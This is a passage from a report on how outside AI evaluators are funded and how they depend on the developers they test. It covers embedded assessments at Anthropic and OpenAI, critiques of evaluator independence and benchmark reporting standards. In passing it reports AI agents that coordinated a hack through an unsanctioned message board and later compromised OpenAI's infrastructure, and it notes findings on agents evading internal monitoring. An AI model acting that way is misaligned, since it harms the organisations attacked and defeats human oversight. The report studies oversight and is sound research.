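Another weakness in the coding is that company credits, which the study's stated rule treats as partial control of infrastructure, did not always receive that rating. Lelapa, a South African company with free Microsoft credits, was rated as having partial control, but Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also used company credits, were rated as having none. Lelapa also had venture funding, which may explain the difference. If the three benchmarks had been rated like Lelapa, no project that ran models would have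 controlled only its design. The study could then compare only partial with full control of resources. That comparison points the same way but is a weaker test of the study's main claim.

### Joint tests by government institutes

To find out whether the African pattern was due only to a lack of money, the researchers also studied joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. They coded the roles of each of the ten members in the three published exercises (November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025), which gave 29 records. Kenya's part in two of these exercises is also counted among the twelve African projects, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

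The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia did not lead but ran its own tests in both later exercises. The reports record no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any exercise. Canada is rich, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The reports don't show whether either country wanted to run the models, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of the other participants.

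Kenya's role in design grew. In February 2025 its staff annotated and analyzed answers in Kiswahili. By July they had also written ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore, however, ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. The automated graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but did not control the graders.

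### What the study found in the programs' terms

Adan and colleagues also examined the programs that had supported the African projects. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, which makes it hard to keep a benchmark up to date as new models come out. They found that no commercial program makes public its rules on what recipients may publish.

OpenAI is at least a partial exception to the second finding, because it tells applicants to read its publication policy before they apply. The study also lists the length of OpenAI's grants as undisclosed, although the program's page gives it as 12 months. The researchers did not see private contracts, so some recipients may have better or worse terms than those on the public pages.

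### Other ways to pay

Philanthropic money is more flexible than credits. An evaluator can spend it on any company's models, on staff and on graders, and the developer being tested can't take it back. Some foundations fund work for several years at a time, but grants end, and Sunbird's work depends on getting another. Some charitable money also comes from the AI industry. Google's charitable arm, for example, helps pay for the Lacuna Fund. Few foundations could afford to replace the largest donations of credits. At the rate the thieves used METR's credits, a year's supply would cost about $10 million.

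A pooled fund could collect money or credits from several developers and let an outside body choose who receives them. No single company could then cut off an evaluator's funding because it disliked a result. NAIRR already works somewhat like this, with more than 25 private partners, according to the NSF. But its partners decide what to donate, and it serves only researchers in the United States. A fund that gave cash would avoid the first problem, though developers would have to keep paying into it.

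Governments could instead require developers to provide free access, as the EU's voluntary code does for some evaluators. This would deal with rising prices better than a fixed grant, because an evaluator could test an expensive new model without finding more money. Providing access also probably costs a developer less than the list price. The evaluator would still have to pay for staff, computers and any grading model from another company. If developers chose who got access, as they largely do under the EU code, they could still leave out evaluators they disliked.

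A duty to provide access would therefore work best if an independent body chose the evaluators and a pooled fund or foundation paid their other costs. Adan and colleagues also want access to last several years and be renewable. For joint tests, they recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish separately.

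## How evaluators come to depend on the developers they test

An evaluator who runs a benchmark through a paid account depends on the developer about as much as any other customer. Evaluators need the developer's cooperation, and often its free credits, to test a model before its release, read its full reasoning or see how the developer trained it. Evaluators who work this way can learn the most about a model, but they also have the most support to lose if the developer dislikes their report.

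### What a developer can take back

| What the evaluator gets | What the developer can withdraw | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | The chance to test the next model | At the next release |
| Free credits | Unspent credits and future grants | Immediately |
| Higher rate limits | Everything above the standard tier | Immediately |
| Confidential information | New documents, data and meetings with staff | Immediately, but evaluators still know what they have already seen |
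| Permission to publish | Particular facts, or publication before a certain date | During the review before publication |

*"Immediately" means that the developer could do it at once in practice. A contract may require notice.*

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) since GPT-4. Early access of this kind is the easiest to withdraw without anyone noticing, since the developer can invite a different evaluator next time, and the one left out might never learn why. Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public information usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

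METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so if a company stopped donating, this could disrupt METR's other work as well as its tests of that company's models.

Evaluators accept this dependence because they can't learn enough from finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face hack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Outsiders can't check a model's development, internal use or monitoring through an API.

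### Anthropic's terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators below METR's tier see less and have more limited rights to publish. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

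Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

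Accenture's arrangement is more commercial. Anthropic pays the firm, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

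### OpenAI's terms

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations. The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
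| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with staff approved by OpenAI |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

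*Sources: OpenAI's announcement, Apollo Research and Transluce.*

These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

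Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff can read the full reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

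The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If one of them behaved badly, Transluce could tell the committee, which will receive the complete findings, but not the public. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep unreleased products secret, but ordinary evaluators can't observe models while they are used only internally.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If an OpenAI researcher described an ignored warning, for example, readers might never hear about it. Apollo Research can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI also can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

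### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack in August 2026 shows how much a short visit can miss. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to understand how its agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack.

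The investigators concentrated on July 7 to July 13. Four subjects were out of scope:

- earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- the way OpenAI had investigated the incident
- the fixes OpenAI planned

Readers could therefore learn what the agents did that week, but not whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or whether its fixes would work. Those questions could have embarrassed the company more. But METR had only six days and might well have left them out anyway, so the narrow scope doesn't prove that OpenAI steered the investigators away from them.

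METR took no payment but relied on a large donation of OpenAI credits. Redactions seem to have been a minor problem, since METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its post noted otherwise.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Redactions mattered far more in November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with the research caused most of the acceleration.

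METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

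For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Three weeks earlier, it had announced much narrower terms for METR's embedded team, which limited redactions to predefined categories. The two sets of terms may apply to different work, and the narrower terms may not cover every METR report on Anthropic.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

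Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same, which would worry many people who want more openness. But it also has a commercial interest in keeping the details secret, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

On the same day, however, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

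Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the review also let readers compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator with only public documents could not have made this comparison.

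### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms that would protect them. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. AEF-1 includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires evaluators to disclose any ownership by a competitor of the company they test. Transluce plans to use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI.

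The forum followed this with an open letter in September 2026, signed by more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions and gives AEF-1 as one example of how to put such terms into practice. Neither company's arrangements clearly meet all five conditions.

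The letter's first condition is independence. AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators must keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. METR refuses payment, which fits this condition well. Accenture is a harder case. The letter doesn't rule out a fixed fee, but Accenture's main business includes helping companies deploy AI, so it may want good relations with AI developers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down.

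Second, companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Both companies use several, but OpenAI has assigned each of its four evaluators a different subject, so they have few chances to disagree about the same evidence.

The third condition, transparency, causes the most trouble. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should follow a time-limited process and protect only intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter lists no exception that would cover every result about an internal-only model, though Anthropic could argue that its November redactions protected intellectual property. OpenAI does better on board access, since Transluce can take its concerns directly to the oversight committee.

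Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have reliable funding even when they reach them. METR refuses fees, so it has none to lose, but a company could still withdraw the tokens or desks it provides. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so OpenAI could still back out after reading the first report. The EU's voluntary code forbids retaliation against some evaluators, but it is unclear how much it would help in such a case.

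Fifth, evaluators should get the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees. METR's access at Anthropic appears to come close to this, but Transluce says its access at OpenAI does not.

### The case against the evaluators' independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, mainly because of personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

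METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens, the companies' main product. Some of its other funding is also linked to the industry. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the organization that METR was spun out of. METR seems to have mostly ended that relationship, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

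Evaluators are also limited by their size. METR had about 35 employees, according to a figure Gyges cites, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they can't monitor all of Anthropic.

Gyges ranks the risk of losing access last among the objections, but it may matter most here. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. A bank can't remove an examiner because it dislikes a report, since the examiner works for the government and has legal powers. But Anthropic could end METR's access, and everyone at METR knows it. Gyges would have preferred a binding agreement that gave a professional auditor enforceable powers.

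*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the whole group of evaluators, tracing links among the forum's twelve member organizations, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety work. For example, one METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding advisor to Transluce, and the head of another member organization, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

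Bak-Coleman's argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The test in METR's own conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks many would, and asks how people would feel if groups with similar ties to BP and Shell inspected the oil industry.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the AEF-1 standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. By his reading, the standard also doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor, is too lenient about family and friends, and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His most fundamental objection is that no such standard can deal with the promise of future access. An evaluator could pass every check and still soften a report in the hope of being invited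 to test the next model.

Some of these gaps would be easy to fix. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. OpenAI's pilot already has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The problem of future access is harder to fix because it would remain as long as companies chose their own evaluators.

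Another criticism is that access may not produce evidence anyone else can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. METR's November assessment lends some support to this criticism. The evaluators saw more than almost any outsider had before, but readers still had to take much of their reasoning on trust.

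### How the evaluators reply

Evaluators mostly respond to this dependence by disclosing it. METR publishes its ties to developers and says when redactions affected its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce promises to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the results.

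Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't make evaluators less dependent on developers. Readers who learn that the most informative evidence is missing still can't examine it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders could then form their own views, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra took part in METR's inquiry at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this level of openness, although METR did not share its prompts or code.

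Readers who can check the evidence have less reason to care who the evaluator's friends are. But Cotra's remedy also needs the developer's permission. Six weeks after she wrote in September, METR's assessment of Anthropic fell well short of her standard because Anthropic withheld consent.

### Does dependence change the findings?

There is little direct evidence that dependence makes evaluators' conclusions more favorable to developers. The critics show that evaluators have reasons to be lenient, but they don't identify any case in which METR, Apollo Research or Transluce changed a finding under pressure.

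METR has published unfavorable findings about Anthropic and OpenAI and kept its access to both companies, which counts against the simplest version of the worry, that evaluators won't criticize developers they depend on. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's November review was also critical, and in October it reported several ways that agents could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring.

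METR published two versions of the May review. One assesses the report as METR first received it, and the other takes account of changes Anthropic planned to make. An appendix explains the differences, and METR recommends reading the original. Publishing both makes the review especially useful, because readers can check whether contact with Anthropic softened the criticism.

These examples can't settle whether dependence on developers softens evaluators' criticism. In both May and November, METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the overall risk was low. A skeptic could call that the safest kind of criticism for an evaluator that wants to be invited back. However, METR gave independent grounds for its agreement in May, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Nobody can count the reports that evaluators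 toned down or never wrote, either.

The evidence that developers influence what evaluators examine and publish is much stronger, because it appears in the terms. OpenAI decides which extra access Transluce gets and keeps results about internal-only models out of the public report. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. Even an unbiased evaluator could write an entirely true report that gives readers too favorable a picture, if the worst problems lay in the parts it could not examine or describe.

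Testing for bias in the conclusions would require comparisons. Medical researchers can study the effect of sponsorship because many groups test similar drugs, some with the manufacturer's money and some without. With ordinary benchmarks, anyone with an account and enough money can rerun a friendly evaluator's test. An embedded assessment is hard to repeat because the developer controls the records and decides who else may see them. A company that wanted to answer critics could give the same records to a second team with no ties to the industry and let both teams publish before seeing each other's conclusions.

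## Reporting results so that readers can judge them

Few readers can repeat an expensive agent test, and almost none can repeat an embedded assessment. The rest have to judge the result by what the evaluator reports, which is usually very little. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and checked whether each reported the basic settings needed to rerun the test. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. The token limit was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%.

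These figures may overstate the problem, because many results came from leaderboards, and the evaluators may have described their settings elsewhere. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

Academic papers also often omit details of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to search the full text of 4,757 papers that tested AI models and found a test date in only 18.4%. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on.

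### What to disclose

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model name and dates of testing | The same name can refer to different models over time |
| Provider or host | Hosts can get different scores from the same weights |
| Reasoning effort, temperature, prompt, tools and scaffold | Each can change the score |
| Limits on tokens, time and steps | A failed attempt may only have run out of budget |
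| Number of tasks and attempts, which attempts count, and margin of error | Small differences may be due to chance |
| Number of failed calls and how they were scored | An error can look like a wrong answer |
| Total cost and token counts | Others can budget for a repeat and compare value for money |
| Who paid, including any credits | The developer may have supported the test |
| Special access | Ordinary customers may be unable to reproduce the result |
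| Terms or agreements that limited testing or publication | Something important may be missing |

Evaluators should write "none" where an item doesn't apply, because readers can't tell an omission from a clean record.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which covers most of the technical details. It has no item on who paid or what the contract allowed, but the AEF-1 standard deals with some of those questions.

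Some details are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that an outside party confirm such details instead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and that a few appeared in none of them.

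### A sample statement

The following statement describes an invented evaluation:

> Eastmoor University tested acme-2-2026-09-14 through Acme AI's own API from November 3 to 9, 2026, on 200 accounting tasks. The agent used high reasoning effort, the default temperature and version 1.4 of the university's public scaffold, which includes the prompt and tools. It could use up to 2 million tokens and 60 minutes per attempt, with no limit on steps. The agent made three attempts at each task and succeeded in 61% of them. The 95% margin of error is 6 points, which covers both the choice of tasks and chance. API errors interrupted 14 of the 600 attempts. The university reran these from the beginning and counted the three that failed again as failures, along with nine other attempts that reached the token limit. The run used 540 million input tokens (430 million of them cached) and 21 million output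 tokens, and cost $1,290 at list prices. Acme AI donated $1,000 in credits, and a university grant paid the rest. The account had higher rate limits than ordinary customers get, but no other special access. Acme AI read a draft a week before publication and requested no changes. Its terms forbid publishing full transcripts, so the university has published only the score for each task.

Readers can use these numbers to estimate how much the limits might have affected the score. If all nine attempts that ran out of tokens had succeeded with more, the score would have risen by only 1.5 points. The three lost to errors could have added another half point.

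### One score or a curve

A single score is enough if spending more would barely change it. Otherwise the order of two models can depend on the budget, as in this invented example:

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 15% |
| $1 | 52% | 45% |
| $10 | 55% | 68% |
| $100 | 55% | 79% |

An evaluator who stopped at $1 per task would report that A was better by 7 points, while one who spent $10 would report that B was better by 13. A and B score the same at about $2.24 per task.

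In a July 2026 note, METR reviews several ways to summarize such curves. The next table applies some of them to the invented models.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $1 per task | 52% | 45% | Misses any gains from spending more |
| Score at the plateau, where more spending stops helping | 55% | Undefined | Undefined if the score keeps rising |
| Spending needed to score 50% | $0.68 | $1.65 | Ignores what the model could do with more |
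| Spending needed to score 60% | Undefined | $4.49 | Undefined if the model never reaches the score |

*Spending between the tested amounts assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.*

Anyone who can afford it can measure a model's score at a high budget, such as $100, but they can safely call that score the model's full ability only if the curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as nearly flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. This means the last doubling had to add less than about 0.3 points.

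The best measure depends on the reader's question. A company that needs 50% accuracy should choose A, which reaches that level for less than half the price. Someone who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should look at B's score at $100 and note that it was still rising.

Publishing the whole curve answers both questions. An evaluator who recorded how much each success cost can draw the curve using only the most expensive runs. METR warns that such a curve may not match the results of separate runs with smaller budgets, because an agent that expects to work for a week may choose a different approach from one that expects to work for a day.

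The curve also depends on which of a model's answers count. When McFadyen and colleagues counted the best answer instead of only the first, scores rose by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. They recommend stating such choices and comparing generations of models at the same budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the cost of their benchmark runs, because otherwise readers can't easily distinguish technical progress from higher spending. Evaluators can report spending in dollars or tokens. Artificial Analysis plots scores on its Decision Index against cost at current token prices, which helps buyers. But the dollar figure changes whenever a provider changes its prices, so evaluators should publish token counts too.

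### Checking a real report

In September, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan published an unusually detailed evaluation in *IB2* (2026). They work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses. They tested eleven systems on 128 office tasks, such as reading documents, combining spreadsheets and querying databases. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with a score of 88.34, and Claude Fable 5 came second with 87.37.

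| Item | What the paper reports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | All models named; the first full run began on July 23, 2026 | Whether providers changed anything around the closed models |
| Host | Named for ten of the eleven systems | The eleventh host, and the software and hardware that hosted services used |
| Settings | Reasoning effort for all; numerical precision for all but the OpenAI and Anthropic models | The precision of those models |
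| Limits | 65,536 tokens requested per reply and 12 tool calls per task | Scores with higher limits |
| Repeats and errors | One run each, with intervals for the choice of tasks | How much scores vary between runs |
| Failed responses | 138, sorted by type and all counted in the scores | How many earlier failures the test program retried for ten of the systems |
| Cost | $245.99 measured in total | Whether the invoices matched |
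| Who paid | Iterate.ai, with no research credits or discounts | Nothing important |
| Special access | No early access | Nothing important |
| Terms | Public terms reviewed; one host banned benchmarking | That host's name |

The paper gives good evidence that readers need to know which host ran the model. The same Qwen3.6-27B weights scored 26.12 on DeepInfra, 62.25 on CoreWeave and 68.27 on a third, unnamed host. DeepInfra accepted only four images per request, while some tasks needed thirteen. CoreWeave advertised replies of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768. Each host had only one run, so chance may explain some of the gap between the CoreWeave score and the highest one.

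Stenstrom and colleagues did not name the host because its terms ban benchmarking. Leaving out the name may not be enough to comply, because the ban covers running the test as well as publishing the result.

Counting failed responses also affected the ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna came fifth, but it would have come first if the researchers had left them out. All eleven of its failures happened because it used up its allowance of tool calls. Readers can't tell whether a larger allowance would have helped it finish or just let it make more useless calls.

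The lowest-scoring system, a pair of GLM models, lost points partly because of a strict formatting rule. In 23 cases it returned valid structured data with extra text around it, which counted as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that a more tolerant program could have read most of these replies, but they didn't rescore them, because their rules forbade changes after they had seen the scores. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how the models would do in software that ignores the extra text.

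The ranking is much less certain than the two decimal places suggest. The interval for the difference between first and second place runs from −2.13 to 4.26 points. Stenstrom and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports only three groups: the top nine systems, then Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, then the GLM pair. A news story that named GPT-5.6 Sol the winner would overstate their findings.

The biggest unknown is the test itself, because Iterate.ai keeps the tasks and answers secret. Readers can't check whether the marking was right or the tasks were fair. The company also developed the benchmark against its own systems, which the researchers admit could bias it. They suggest applying their method to someone else's public benchmark, which would let readers check much more.

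### When nobody can repeat the test

Stenstrom and colleagues kept the Qwen3.6-27B score in their table but marked it as impossible for outsiders to reproduce, because they had withheld the host. Evaluators face a similar choice when a provider changes or retires a model they tested. They can publish the transcripts, mark the result as dated or withdraw a comparison that is no longer valid.

Publishing transcripts is usually best, provided the evaluator saved them and the terms allow it. Other people can then look for errors and rescore the answers. For example, they could use the GLM transcripts to find out how much the formatting rule affected the scores.

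Some evaluators need to keep their questions secret, as Gray Swan does for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. They could let an outside reviewer check the transcripts, then publish them once the benchmark is no longer in use.

Retiring a model doesn't make its score wrong if the original test was sound. The evaluator should keep the score, with the test date and a note that the model is no longer available. Reuel and colleagues' database had a field for whether a model or benchmark was still maintained, but nobody had filled it in. If a model has changed under the same name, the evaluator should add the new score beside the old one, with both dates.

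Dating a result also means limiting the conclusion to the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in their study drew conclusions about AI in general. Writing "GPT-4 failed this test in March 2024" instead of "AI fails this test" keeps the claim accurate even if a newer model passes before the paper appears.

An evaluator should withdraw a comparison if the difference in scores may come from the test conditions and nobody can rerun one of the models. Suppose an old model was allowed 1 million tokens per task and its successor 10 million, and the old model is no longer available. If the evaluator recorded how many tokens the new model had used when each attempt succeeded, it can still compare the two at 1 million tokens. Without that record, it should keep both scores but withdraw the claim that the new model is better. It should also explain why, because readers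 may otherwise suspect that the developer had the comparison removed.
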